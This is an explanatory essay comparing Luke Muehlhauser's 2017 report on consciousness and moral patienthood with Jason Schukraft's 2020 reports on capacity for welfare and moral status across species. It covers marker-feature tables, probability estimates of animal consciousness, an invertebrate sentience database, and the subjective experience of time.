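# Jason Schukraft and Luke Muehlhauser on comparing the moral importance of different minds

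## The two projects and the question they share

Comparing the moral importance of different minds is partly a problem in ethics and partly one in the study of consciousness. It raises two questions: which beings matter morally for their own sake, and how much a benefit to one kind of being counts compared with a benefit to another. Charities and their funders answer both, at least implicitly, whenever they choose to help one species over another. Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* gives an example in which fishes, pigs and humans all matter morally, and a fixed sum of money could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. A funder who wants to do the most good has to know how these outcomes compare.

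Muehlhauser wrote the report to inform grantmaking at the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving. He joined in 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where he was executive director, and now leads grantmaking on AI governance, according to Coefficient Giving's page on him. He says he is not a specialist in consciousness, and his report runs to about 140,000 words because it covers many fields shallowly. Jason Schukraft, who took up the problem after him, has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Texas at Austin. He worked on it at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and moved to Coefficient Giving in April 2022, according to its page on him.

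The 2017 report came out in June, and Muehlhauser updated it in January 2018. He investigated which beings are likely to be conscious but put off the question of how much each of them counts, so the report does not settle the example of the trout, the pigs and the people. He returned to that question in August 2018 in a short post, *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, which he described as brainstorming rather than his endorsed view. Schukraft's five reports followed in 2020. The first, *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, cited here as Schukraft (2020), appeared on 18 May and sets out the conceptual framework. *How to Measure Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status*, which covers methods, came out on 1 June. Two reports on the subjective experience of time followed on 27 July and 3 August, and one on the intensity of pleasure and pain on 30 October.

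### Who counts, and what is being weighed

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally in their own right. Schukraft says such a being has "moral standing" and illustrates the idea with a coffee mug, which you can damage but cannot wrong.

The criterion Muehlhauser investigated is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. He defines it by example, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Sensations, vivid emotions and dreams count, while the release of growth hormone presumably does not. Muehlhauser adds that as a teenager he would sometimes twist an ankle during a game and feel nothing for about five seconds, until the play ended and the pain began. The pain is a clear example of consciousness, while whatever his nervous system was doing in those five seconds is probably an example of unconscious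 processing.

Schukraft starts from sentience in a narrow sense, the capacity for valenced experience (experience that feels good or bad). He thinks sentience is likely enough for moral standing, and he treats agency, which is having desires and plans, as a more controversial basis for it. Muehlhauser's view is close to this in practice, since he suspects that a conscious being with no valenced experience might not concern him morally.

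Moral weight is how much a being's experience counts relative to a typical human's, which is set at 1. In a 2018 post, Muehlhauser explains the idea by asking how much ten seconds of a typical trout's experience of some injury matters compared with ten seconds of a typical human's experience of the same injury. For simplicity, he assumes that only the moment-by-moment character of conscious experience matters, so breaking a promise is bad only to the extent that it makes someone feel worse.

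### Capacity for welfare

Schukraft instead distinguishes a being's capacity for welfare from its realized welfare. Welfare is whatever is good or bad for a being in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Capacity for welfare is the range between the best and the worst a being can fare, and realized welfare is how it actually fares.

How well or badly an animal can fare depends on which circumstances count as possible. If a gestation crate is taken as given, the pig inside it can only fare badly, yet people object to the crate because her life could go much better. A god could perhaps give the pig a superhuman mind, or a genetic engineer could breed a pig with enormous pleasures, but neither possibility bears on how to treat the pigs that exist. Schukraft therefore limits capacity to the normal variation among typical members of a species. He borrows the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's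 distinction between potential and capacity. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece after practice, but only a few have the capacity to play one now. The range may also be asymmetric, with lows more extreme than the highs.

Whether species differ in this capacity depends on what welfare consists of. On objective-list theories, it consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge, virtue and pleasure, and many animals lack the faculties that some of these goods require. Octopuses are solitary and may never have a true friend, and frogs may never be wise if wisdom requires contemplation. These theories almost automatically imply lower capacities for most animals, but philosophers wrote the lists with human lives in mind. Schukraft conceded this to a commenter on the report and said he knew of no list in the literature that included a good humans can't attain.

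Hedonists identify welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, so for them the intensity of feeling matters most. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that anticipation and detailed memory make a human dying of cancer likely to suffer more than a mouse. Schukraft notes that understanding can also dull pain. His dog, at the vet for a painful procedure, does not know what the pain is for or that it will end. And if pain evolved as a teaching signal, animals that learn less easily may need a stronger signal, in which case humans might on average have the mildest pains in the animal kingdom. But he answers that these points concern how much animals do suffer, not how much they could. He suggests that emotional and physical torture together can produce more pain than physical torture alone. That example only compares humans with humans, so it does not rule out a simpler animal whose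 physical pain exceeds a human's physical and emotional pain combined.

Desire-fulfilment theorists measure welfare by how far a being gets what it wants, and some of them think humans have a greater capacity for welfare because human desires are more numerous and complex. Schukraft doubts this, because a honey bee may want to visit every flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis may have a stronger desire to mate than any human has ever had for anything. Satisfying more desires also doesn't always make a life better, as Derek Parfit argued with the case of an addict who satisfies a craving every few minutes. Schukraft concludes that most plausible theories imply some difference in capacity between species, but none of them determines how large it is. Some theories imply no difference. On the view that Tatjana Višak defends, a squirrel that is as well off as a squirrel can be fares just as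 well as a human who is as well off as a human can be.

### Moral status

Suppose a mouse and a human gain the same amount of welfare. If the human's gain matters more, the human has higher moral status. Unitarians think moral status does not vary between beings. Schukraft's representative unitarian is Singer, who holds that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, whoever feels them. Unitarians can still prioritize humans over mice in many cases, on the grounds that humans often have more welfare at stake.

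Shelly Kagan defends the hierarchical view, on which a unit of welfare is worth more in a being of higher status. He argues that moral standing rests chiefly on the capacities for welfare and rational choice, that these come in degrees, and that individuals who have more of them should count for more. But Schukraft points out that age also comes in degrees, and a voting age of 18 is no reason to give older voters' votes more weight.

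Kagan also relies on a puzzle about equality. A mouse might have a welfare of 9 out of a possible 10, and a human 10 out of a possible 100. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off must help the mouse first, though the mouse is nearly as well off as it could be. Kagan cannot take that verdict seriously, and he avoids it by discounting the mouse's welfare for its lower status. The philosopher Nicolas Delon, commenting on Schukraft's report, warned that this kind of reasoning may only rationalise whatever allocation people already find acceptable. Kagan's view also risks double counting, because a being with a small capacity for welfare can gain only a little, and if that small capacity also lowers its status, the little it gains counts for less. Schukraft thinks these are decent reasons to reject Kagan's view, and says he is not very sympathetic to the hierarchy.

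He still wanted a unit that both camps could use. Status-adjusted welfare is an amount of welfare multiplied by the recipient's moral status, which ranges from 0 to 1. Unitarians give every being with moral standing the same status, so the adjustment changes nothing for them. The table applies this measure to the trout, the pigs and the people, using invented figures for welfare gains and moral status.

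| Group | Individuals | Welfare gain each | Total if status is equal | Assumed status | Status-adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Pigs | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 0.5 | 6,000 |
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

On these figures, a unitarian would help the pigs and a hierarchist would help the humans. If each trout gained 2 units instead of 0.5, the unitarian would switch to the trout, but the hierarchist would still help the humans. Because the choice depends on these figures, much of the later reports is about how anyone could measure them.

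The arithmetic also depends on small benefits adding up. Jean Kazez, another defender of hierarchy, thinks it might make sense to save one chimpanzee rather than any number of squirrels. Schukraft thinks this is unlikely to be right because he sees no principled place to put the threshold. If no number of squirrels can outweigh a chimpanzee, it is unclear whether enough meerkats could, since their happiness might lie somewhere between the two.

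### Different starting points

Much of the contrast between the two projects comes from what each author was willing to assume. Muehlhauser states four assumptions about consciousness and mostly leaves the arguments for them to others. He assumes physicalism, the view that physical processes will fully explain consciousness, and functionalism, the view that anything that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. He also assumes illusionism, the view that consciousness is real but some of its apparent features are not, much as the visual field seems unbroken even though each eye has a blind spot.

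Muehlhauser's fourth assumption is that consciousness has fuzzy boundaries, both between beings and within a single mind. This assumption complicates his own question more than the others do. He explains it with a story about two peoples, one that holds water sacred and one that holds life sacred. When chemists discover that water is H2O, the water-lovers know what to value. Biologists find no such formula for life, only a long list of processes, some of which occur in viruses, spores and crystals, and the life-lovers split into factions. Muehlhauser expects the science of consciousness to turn out like the science of life. If so, "is a trout conscious?" may have no clear answer, and people who began with similar values may end up disagreeing about which processes matter.

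Muehlhauser's moral judgments are forecasts of what he would value if he knew more and had longer to think. He does not look for moral facts that would settle such disputes. In the most demanding version of the exercise, he imagines many copies of himself studying the facts and arguments and then advising him. He ran only a small part of this procedure for the report, and he does not expect all his readers to end up with the same values even if they ran all of it. He is therefore open about where his conclusions come from, but they apply only to people who share his intuitions.

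Schukraft tries to be as neutral between theories as possible. He goes through rival accounts of welfare and status and collects the features that recur in them, such as intensity of feeling, self-awareness, sociability and long-term planning. He reasons that a feature that matters on many theories is a safer guide than one that matters on a single theory, which may be false. His neutrality is limited because he assumes that the same theory of welfare holds for every species, and because the literature he surveys has a human bias. He also thinks there is a fact of the matter about whether a given animal feels pleasure or pain, which is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's view that consciousness is a fuzzy concept.

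### Why the probability of sentience is not enough

Schukraft argues that funders need to do more than discount each animal's welfare by the probability that it is sentient, which is higher for cows than for fish and higher for fish than for insects. He quotes Appendix Z.7 of the 2017 report, where Muehlhauser observes that, for the animals of most interest, it is hard to justify a probability of moral patienthood much below 1% or much above 99%. Moral weights could plausibly differ by several orders of magnitude. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% multiplies an animal's expected importance by 99, whereas raising the moral weight from 0.0001 to 1 multiplies it by 10,000. The gap is wider still in the 2018 post, because Muehlhauser's probabilities for any animal as complex as a crab range only from 0.2 to 1, a factor of five.

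Schukraft adds that the two rankings may differ in order. Insects might be less likely than crustaceans to be sentient but, if sentient, experience far more subjective time per minute, which could give them a much higher expected value. He concludes that a funder should apply both discounts. His argument shows that moral weight matters a great deal to the result, but not that anyone can find it out. Muehlhauser remarked in the same appendix that weights are harder to estimate than probabilities of patienthood, and partly depend on them.

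Besides quoting Muehlhauser, Schukraft thanks him for feedback on the report. In a note, he calls Muehlhauser's 2018 figures "the best justified estimates of which I'm aware", while stressing how wide their ranges are.

Schukraft did not adopt the term "moral weight" because he thought it favoured the hierarchical side, since unitarianism could be informally described as the view that rejects moral weights. He also found the term ambiguous. It might mean that two individuals have different amounts at stake, as when $100 matters more to a very poor person than to a billionaire, or that equal stakes count unequally. A commenter replied that his own term, "status-adjusted welfare", sounds even less neutral, and Schukraft said he was not wedded to it. Muehlhauser's use of "moral weight" is indeed ambiguous. Schukraft took him to mean capacity for welfare, but Muehlhauser's 2018 comparison of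 ten seconds of injury concerns what animals typically feel, which is closer to realized welfare. Schukraft's collected reports still appear online as the *Moral Weight Series*.

### Horta's objection

The philosopher Oscar Horta criticized the framework in the comments under Schukraft's first report. Horta, a unitarian, was surprised that the report treated impartiality as an open question. He argued that equal interests should count equally, and that "moral status" is one of the main devices philosophers use to deny this. In his view, if a mouse and a human have different interests in staying alive, those interests may count differently, but that is no reason to discount an interest they share.

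Horta also doubted that capacity for welfare is very useful. Suppose Nemo the fish has a smaller capacity than Jason the human, and someone must cause either some pain to Jason or a slightly worse pain to Nemo. Other things equal, hurting Nemo would be wrong because his pain would be worse, even though his capacity is smaller. Horta feared that people would use capacity as a rule of thumb for who counts more, and go on neglecting fishes and invertebrates despite their numbers.

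Another commenter illustrated the same worry with a numerical example. In it, chicken welfare ranges from −2 to +2 and cow welfare from −5 to +5, while farmed chickens average −1 and farmed cows −0.5. Preventing a period of farmed chicken life would then do more good than preventing the same period of farmed cow life, even though cows have the greater capacity for welfare.

On moral status, Schukraft replied that too many thoughtful people accept a hierarchy for him to dismiss it outright. Horta answered that thoughtful people have defended almost every view. On capacity for welfare, Schukraft conceded that realized welfare is what ultimately matters, but he defended capacity as evidence about realized welfare in one common situation. Fish farming and commercial fishing probably inflict some of the worst conditions a fish can experience, and if all the fish are near the bottom of their welfare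 range, the species whose ranges extend lower are suffering more. This defence works for extreme harms, but for mild harms or animals in very different conditions, a funder would need to know the actual welfare levels.

Horta remained sceptical that anyone could measure the ranges. He argued that an animal with very simple experiences might feel them as intensely as a human does, because pain serves to motivate and simple minds may need at least as much motivation as complex ones. Most of the evidence about unfamiliar animals concerns how much complexity they can handle rather than how strongly they feel. Schukraft acknowledged that much of his confidence in large differences between species came from non-hedonistic theories of welfare, which Horta does not accept.

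## Using observable features to judge consciousness and capacity for welfare

Nobody can observe another animal's experience directly, so Schukraft and Muehlhauser had to infer it from anatomy and behaviour. Muehlhauser found three ways of doing this in the literature and tried all of them for his 2017 report. A researcher can pick a theory of consciousness and work out which animals satisfy it, list features that suggest consciousness and check which animals have them, or argue that one structure or ability is necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

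### Why he relied on no single theory

Researchers have kept proposing new theories of consciousness, based on very different assumptions. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that most researchers find none of the theories promising, since otherwise the field would have narrowed the list over the past couple of decades.

Muehlhauser's example is a theory by the philosopher Michael Tye, on which a mental state is conscious if it carries information that can directly affect beliefs and desires, concerns general properties rather than particular objects, and is finer-grained than the subject's concepts. Tye uses it to explain blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly what is there. They do not believe their guesses, so on Tye's account the information does not affect their beliefs in the way consciousness requires.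 Muehlhauser asks what notion of belief excludes these guesses but includes other weakly held impressions, and what precise predictions the theory makes. Tye concludes that some insects are conscious, but Muehlhauser thinks the same reasoning would imply that some webcams are too.

How many animals count as conscious also depends on the theory. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it. That requires a more capable brain than Tye's theory does, so fewer animals are likely to qualify. Muehlhauser is more sympathetic to higher-order theories, but he did not base his estimates on them.

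### The table of marker features

Arguments for animal consciousness usually rely on analogy. Muehlhauser believes his mother is conscious because she talks about experience as he does, reacts as he does and has nearly the same kind of brain. The analogy is weaker for a chimpanzee, and weaker still for a pig or a fish. The philosopher Gary Varner illustrates how such arguments can fail with an argument that cattle probably hatch from eggs, because turkeys do and both are warm-blooded animals that people eat. Biologists can dismiss this argument because they know how reproduction works and therefore which similarities matter, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about consciousness.

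Muehlhauser's remedy was to cover far more features and species than usual, so that readers could ignore any features that were irrelevant under their own theories. His table lists about 40 marker features for eight species, ranging from humans to the bacterium *E. coli*. In the sample rows below, question marks show where he was unsure. Nociceptors are structures that detect damage or the threat of it.

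| Feature | Human | Chimpanzee | Cow | Chicken | Rainbow trout | Gazami crab | Fruit fly | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | n/a | 6.7 | 96.5 | 311.9 | 453.3 | 796.6 | 796.6 | 4,290 |
| Neurons in brain (millions) | 86,060 | unavailable | unavailable | ~221 | unavailable | unavailable | 0.12 | n/a |
| Has nociceptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? |
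| Reports its experiences to scientists | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tool use | Yes | | | | | | | |

A blank cell in Muehlhauser's table means that he did not take the time to investigate or found no clear answer. Blanks are common. He filled in only the human cell for grief, intentional deception and theory of mind, and left the row on teaching others empty even for humans. He took many entries from a single study without reading it carefully, and no specialist checked them. He therefore drew almost no conclusions about particular animals from the table. He did come to think that most arguments from analogy use too few features, and that a short list can favour whichever answer its author wants. For example, someone arguing for fish consciousness could list the abilities to form mental representations and to link a present state to a memory, and fish would score the same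 as humans.

A separate column records whether humans sometimes perform a function without being conscious of it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who stopped in mid-sentence during an epileptic seizure, drank from a coffee cup, touched a vase and walked to the door, apparently unaware of any of it. If a person can do all this unconsciously, similar behaviour in a fish is weaker evidence of consciousness than it looks, and Muehlhauser asks whether fishes might be continuously "sleepwalking". Another column covers the nervous system of the human gut, which has about 400 million neurons, nearly twice as many as a chicken's brain, though few people think it is conscious. Slime moulds can solve mazes without any neurons.

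Muehlhauser finds it plausible that any intelligent behaviour could in principle occur without consciousness. He imagines a giant lookup table that lists every possible input to a human brain and the brain's response. A machine that took its responses from this table would act like a person and even talk about its feelings, but he thinks it would not be conscious. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, so the example leaves open whether any real animal behaves intelligently without being conscious, and he thinks many animals probably do have experiences. He also takes seriously the possibility that human brains contain experiences that their owners cannot introspect or report. In that case, some supposedly unconscious human behaviour is actually conscious, and the column overstates what humans do unconsciously.

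### Whether consciousness requires a cortex

Much of the table would have been redundant if there had been a convincing necessary condition for consciousness. The best-known candidate is having a cortex (the outer layer of the cerebral hemispheres), or more specifically the part of it called the neocortex. Chickens and trout have no neocortex, so if consciousness required one, neither would be conscious.

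Muehlhauser looked closely at evidence from human vision for the view that consciousness requires a cortex. According to the leading theory, visual information travels from the back of the brain along two streams. The ventral stream identifies objects and usually leads to conscious sight, while the dorsal stream guides movements such as reaching, without awareness. Both run through the cortex, so the theory would at most support the idea that consciousness requires certain cortical regions. Other evidence is that patients in a persistent vegetative state show much less activity in parts of the cortex. Muehlhauser did not check whether research on pain, emotion and memory fits the same pattern, and he expected it to be less clear than the research on vision.

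On the other side, the neuroscientist Björn Merker described children born with almost no cerebral hemispheres who smile, laugh, cry and prefer particular toys and tunes. In a later survey of 108 caregivers, 94% thought their child could feel pain. But these children cannot report experiences, and most have some remaining cortex, which may have taken over functions it does not normally perform.

Muehlhauser also discusses Mike, a chicken that a Colorado farmer beheaded in 1945. The axe left most of the brain stem and one ear, and Mike lived for another 18 months, trying to crow and preen. People can cite Mike as evidence that a brain stem is enough for consciousness or, if they think consciousness requires a cortex, as evidence of how much an animal can do unconsciously. Even proof that humans need a cortex to be conscious would not show that other animals do, because the relevant functions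 may have moved into the cortex as mammals evolved and may still be located elsewhere in the brains of fish and birds.

Muehlhauser concluded that there was not even a moderately strong case for the requirement, though he did not claim to have refuted it. He had hoped to find a point in the animal kingdom where the probability of consciousness drops sharply, but found none among animals with nervous systems. Because he saw no large, knowable difference between chickens and fish, the Open Philanthropy Project began to look into grants for fish welfare.

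### Four factors and a set of probabilities

Muehlhauser still gave probabilities, which the table below lists beside the four factors he thought had influenced him most. Two question marks show his roughest guesses.

| Animal | Evolutionary distance (million years) | Brain similarity to humans | Behavioural sophistication | Neurons | Probability of consciousness | Probability of consciousness he would care about |
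|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.7 | High | High | ~28 billion?? | 85% | 90% |
| Cow | 96.5 | Moderate/high | Low | ~10 billion?? | 75% | 80% |
| Chicken | 311.9 | Low/moderate | Low | ~221 million | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 453.3 | Low | Low | ~12 million?? | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit fly | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | 0.12 million | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crab | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | 0.1 million?? | 7% | 20% |

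The last column is higher because he suspects that, on reflection, he would care about a slightly broader class of processes than consciousness as people define it from human examples. He also gave AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, less than 5% in both columns.

An animal's evolutionary closeness to humans and its brain's similarity to the human brain are evidence of consciousness because humans are the only species known to be conscious. Sophisticated behaviour is evidence partly because an animal with more abilities meets the criteria of more of the competing theories of consciousness. Having more neurons is evidence because a brain with more processing power runs a greater variety of computations, some of which might be conscious.

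Muehlhauser first estimated the probabilities by intuition rather than calculating them from these factors. He then asked himself what seemed to be influencing him and filled in the factors, after which some of the numbers shifted a little. The factors therefore partly explain his judgments but do not independently support them. For example, the fly gets a higher probability than the crab in both columns, even though the two animals score the same on three factors and he guessed the crab's neuron count from a figure for lobsters.

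Muehlhauser recorded his probabilities six times between July and October 2016, using a form with exercises to reduce the influence of his earlier answers. They changed very little, but that isn't evidence that they were right. He says he has little reason to think they are well calibrated, and he was unsure whether anyone should act on them. He published them partly because explicit numbers are easier to argue with. He also thought it hard to justify a probability below 5% for any animal with many more neurons than the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302, or above 95% for any species but humans.

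### The invertebrate database

Muehlhauser's suggestion that someone compile a large reference work on the evidence about consciousness prompted Rethink Priorities to build a database on invertebrates, in a project that ran from May 2018 to June 2019. Schukraft worked on it with Daniela Waldhorn, Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford, and was the main author of Rethink Priorities' account of the project's methods, *Invertebrate Sentience: A Useful Empirical Resource* (2019).

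The team chose 53 features in eight groups: anatomy, reactions to harmful stimuli, learning, cognitive sophistication, trade-offs between motives, signs of mood, responses to drugs, and navigation. Some of the evidence involves much more than reflexes. Shore crabs normally choose a dark chamber over a bright one, but when they received mild shocks in the dark one, they increasingly chose the bright one. After shocks that had nothing to do with light, crayfish began to avoid light, and a drug for human anxiety removed the aversion.

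The database covers 18 groups of organisms. Twelve are invertebrates, and the other six are included for comparison: humans, cows and chickens as likely cases of consciousness, and plants, protists and prokaryotes (which include bacteria) as unlikely ones. The comparisons help a reader judge how well each feature indicates consciousness. There is some evidence that plants learn by association, so the same ability is weaker evidence of consciousness in an insect. Cows fail the mirror test, in which an animal must use its reflection to notice a mark on its body, so an ant's failure is little evidence that it isn't conscious.

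For each organism and feature, the researchers first decided whether there was enough evidence to make a judgment. If there was, they placed the probability that the organism has the feature in one of four bands, each 25 percentage points wide. The bands record only confidence that a feature is present, so they do not distinguish an animal with a slightly centralized nervous system from one with a highly centralized one. A group counted as having a feature if any species in it did, and spiders alone include about 45,000 species. The team had criticized an earlier table of pain indicators for using this rule, which can make a group seem to have many of the indicators when no single species in it does. Most of their own groups were much narrower than that table's, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They did not weight the features because they thought any defensible weights would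 span very wide ranges.

The four researchers could not agree whether to publish probabilities of sentience, so several months later each gave a personal view. In Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues' *Opinion: Estimating Invertebrate Sentience* (2019), Waldhorn sorted the organisms into verbal categories and Davis gave ranges. Both appear in the table.

| Organism | Waldhorn: is it conscious? | Davis: range |
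|---|---|---|
| Cows | Very probably yes | 60–95% |
| Chickens | Very probably yes | 50–90% |
| Octopuses | Very probably yes | 30–90% |
| Crabs, crayfish | Probably yes | 5–60% |
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5–50% |
| Honey bees | Probably yes | 2–50% |
| Ants, spiders, cockroaches | Possibly yes | 2–50% |
| Sea hares (a kind of sea slug) | Possibly no | about 0.001–5% |
| Earthworms | Probably no | about 0.001–20% |
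| *C. elegans*, moon jellyfish | Probably no | about 0 to under 1% |
| Plants | Very probably no | about 0% |

Waldhorn and Davis had studied the same evidence, but Waldhorn ranks sea hares above earthworms, while Davis gives earthworms a much higher probability of being conscious than sea hares. Davis largely disregarded simple conditioned learning after finding it almost everywhere, even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. Hurford, who also gave numerical probabilities, came to think many invertebrates were much more likely to be conscious than he had assumed, partly because he found it hard to name a sophisticated ability that cows and chickens have but honey bees lack. He gave particular weight to social learning, flexible tool use, play and centralized information processing.

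Schukraft declined to give numbers. He argued that a score for one species of fruit fly is little use to a charity whose work would affect insects in general, that readers would remember the numbers and forget the caveats, and that such guesses could put off the scientists Rethink Priorities needed as collaborators. He was willing to make rough comparisons, judging that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have the strongest case among invertebrates, and that the evidence for crustaceans such as crabs and for social insects is much stronger than for jellyfish or worms. In an earlier post from the same project, Rethink Priorities had concluded that there was modest evidence of sentience in some large groups of invertebrates. It had recommended that animal advocates in the effective altruism movement spend more on invertebrates, which then received under 1% of their total spending.

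### From consciousness to capacity for welfare

In his second report of 2020, Schukraft turned to how much welfare an animal can have. This is harder to infer from similar evidence than whether the animal is conscious. Nociceptors are some reason to think that a crab can feel pain, but they don't indicate how its worst pain compares with a pig's.

One option, which Schukraft calls the holistic approach, is for experts to make overall judgments about trade-offs between species. They might say how many minutes of a lobster's suffering are as bad as a hundred minutes of a frog's, or how much human life they would give up for an extra life as another animal. Shelly Kagan would not give up a single day for an entire extra life as a fly. Since a human life lasts more than 28,000 days, he infers that a fly's life contains less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. Schukraft replies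 that much of this gap comes from the difference in lifespan. A fruit fly lives for about 30 days, so Kagan's refusal implies only that a fly's day contains less than a thirtieth of the welfare in a human day.

The approach requires few resources, and Schukraft thinks a simple formula is unlikely to do better than an expert's overall judgment. But survey answers to such questions vary widely. The blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how many animals were worth one human, and the median answers included 500 chickens and 50 cows. When a reader repeated the survey with 263 people, the medians were 25 chickens and 3 cows. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people and found that one natural way of analysing the answers supported Alexander's figures, while another supported the reader's.

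Those were members of the public, but Schukraft doubts that experts are immune to the same influences. People favour animals that are large, furry or big-eyed. In one survey, they objected to killing mice and rats for food but typically not for research or pest control, presumably because they find the idea of eating them unappealing. Such errors are hard to detect because nobody can check an intuition about an animal's value against a known correct answer.

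Schukraft prefers the atomistic approach, which breaks the question into parts. Researchers would first list the features that matter on various theories of welfare and moral status, then find measurable stand-ins for them, and finally score about 30 features in about 30 orders of animals. An algorithm could combine the scores, or experts could use them to inform their judgments. He estimated the work at 5,000 to 7,000 hours. The approach would let people who disagree about an animal see which score or weight they disagree about.

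Each stage has its own difficulties. Orders are so broad that humans share one with lemurs. General intelligence has no agreed measure even in humans, and pigeons have beaten people at recognizing rotated symbols, a task from a standard IQ test. The biologist Daniel McShea doubts that it makes sense to ask whether baboons are smarter than dusky titi monkeys, since baboons apply their intelligence to dominance hierarchies and titis to keeping a mate.

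The animal studies may also be wrong. Journals prefer surprising results, so they may publish too many reports of clever animals, and researchers have little incentive to repeat one another's experiments. Muehlhauser had the same worry about his own table. He thought the trend towards finding sophisticated behaviour in more species would survive even if 60% of the findings that a sceptical textbook author accepts failed to replicate, but anyone compiling a database would need to know which 40% to keep. Schukraft points out that scientists have also long been prejudiced against crediting animals with complex minds, which would cause errors in the opposite direction, though he thinks it unlikely that the two biases cancel out.

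### How the weights can decide the ranking

Even if we could score every feature perfectly, we would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Jean Kazez doubts that anyone can rank bowerbirds, crows and wolves, because the order depends on whether artistic ability, intelligence or sociability matters most. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that a crow gets 10 for intelligence and 4 for sociability, and a wolf gets 7 and 8. If intelligence has 70% of the weight and sociability has the rest, the crow ranks higher, by 8.2 to 7.3. If intelligence has 30%, the wolf ranks higher, by 7.7 to 5.8. The order switches when intelligence has about 57% of the weight, so anyone who can defend weights on both sides of that figure cannot rank the two animals.

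The scale used for each feature can also change how animals rank. A commenter on Schukraft's report asked whether researchers should transform a score, such as a neuron count, before adding it to others. In one example with equal weights, a wolf scores 7.5 and a crow scores 7. Squaring the scores first, on the view that exceptional abilities count for more, puts the crow ahead, 58 to 56.5.

Schukraft adds that a feature's weight may depend on what accompanies it. Honey bees and cows both care for their young, but this might count for more in cows if they have a greater capacity for choice. He concedes that the defensible weights could range so widely that the project would be almost useless to a funder. The weights also have the same problem he found in the holistic approach, because they rest on judgments that nobody can check against a known answer. Jacob Peacock, another commenter, thought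 the two approaches overlap too much to be worth separating, and Schukraft agreed that expert judgment is important in both.

Michael Plant objected that the report didn't explain how to check such judgments, and compared it to a plan for reaching space that says to build a spaceship but not how. Schukraft answered that people know a good deal about how babies feel even though babies can't describe it, so indirect evidence can work without language. Plant accepted this, but said that one can assume other humans have roughly the same capacity for happiness, whereas a chicken's might be a tenth or a hundredth of a person's, and he saw no way to test which intuition was right. Schukraft replied with an example of a feature that scientists have already measured in many species, the speed at which a flickering light begins to look steady.

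## Estimating how fast and how intensely other animals experience

Schukraft's example of the flickering light bears on the clock speed of consciousness, one of three possible sources of moral weight that Muehlhauser had proposed in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*. The other two were the unity of consciousness and the intensity of good and bad feelings. Muehlhauser gave each of the three only a few paragraphs, and Schukraft later examined speed and intensity at length.

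### Muehlhauser's three features

A hummingbird reacts to some things much faster than a person can. Muehlhauser reasoned that if any of those reactions are under conscious control, the bird probably has more moments of experience per minute. He expected smaller animals to be faster in general, based on an argument from the economist Robin Hanson. A stick twice as long takes twice as long to swing back and forth, so large bodies move slowly, and a brain gains little by reacting faster than its limbs can move. Muehlhauser thought people commonly value an experience by how long it feels. On that view, if a hummingbird has three times as many moments of experience per minute as a human, a minute of its pleasure is worth three minutes of comparable human pleasure.

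Unity is how far a being's experiences belong together. Someone who hears a rumba while watching a bartender mix a drink has a single experience that includes both. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks animal consciousness is much less unified than human consciousness, and gives most animals little moral weight partly for that reason. Muehlhauser noted that less unity might also mean more weight. If a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness, that patient might count roughly twice, and the same reasoning could apply to an animal with a divided mind.

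To show how widely intensity can vary, he guessed that he would endure about ten seconds of the worst pain he had ever felt to avoid two months of the mildest discomfort. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, his worst pain was about half a million times as intense as the mildest discomfort. He suspected that animals feel less intensely than humans, but thought they might feel more intensely because they have no stream of words to distract them. These possibilities are a major reason his ranges of moral weight are so wide.

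### Why felt duration might matter

In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) argues that felt duration matters morally in the same way as felt intensity. Two animals may feel different amounts of pain from the same electric shock, and what matters morally is the pain, not the voltage. Similarly, he thinks that if one animal has more moments of experience per minute than another, it suffers more during a minute of equally intense pain. He therefore values an experience by multiplying its felt intensity by its felt duration.

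Felt duration differs from a person's estimate of how long something took. A dull afternoon seems long, but people don't appear to move in slow motion and music doesn't sound slower. Schukraft treats most such cases as errors of judgment or memory that leave the amount of experience unchanged. Similarly, a woman with short-term memory loss who stubs her toe still feels the pain, even if she forgets it at once.

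Oscar Horta's doubts about capacity for welfare apply less to the rate of experience than to its range of intensity. A wide range affects an animal's life only if the animal reaches the extremes, whereas a faster rate makes every feeling last longer subjectively. A funder who cares only about how animals actually fare would therefore still want to know the rate.

### The evidence that rates differ

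People in car accidents or combat often report that time slowed down, as do some people on mind-altering drugs. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think the reports from emergencies arise because mental activity really does speed up. The neuroscientist David Eagleman and his colleagues suspect that fear makes people form richer memories, so the event seems longer afterwards. If the rate of experience really can change within one person, Schukraft sees no good reason why only humans would have this ability, and natural selection could have given species different resting rates.

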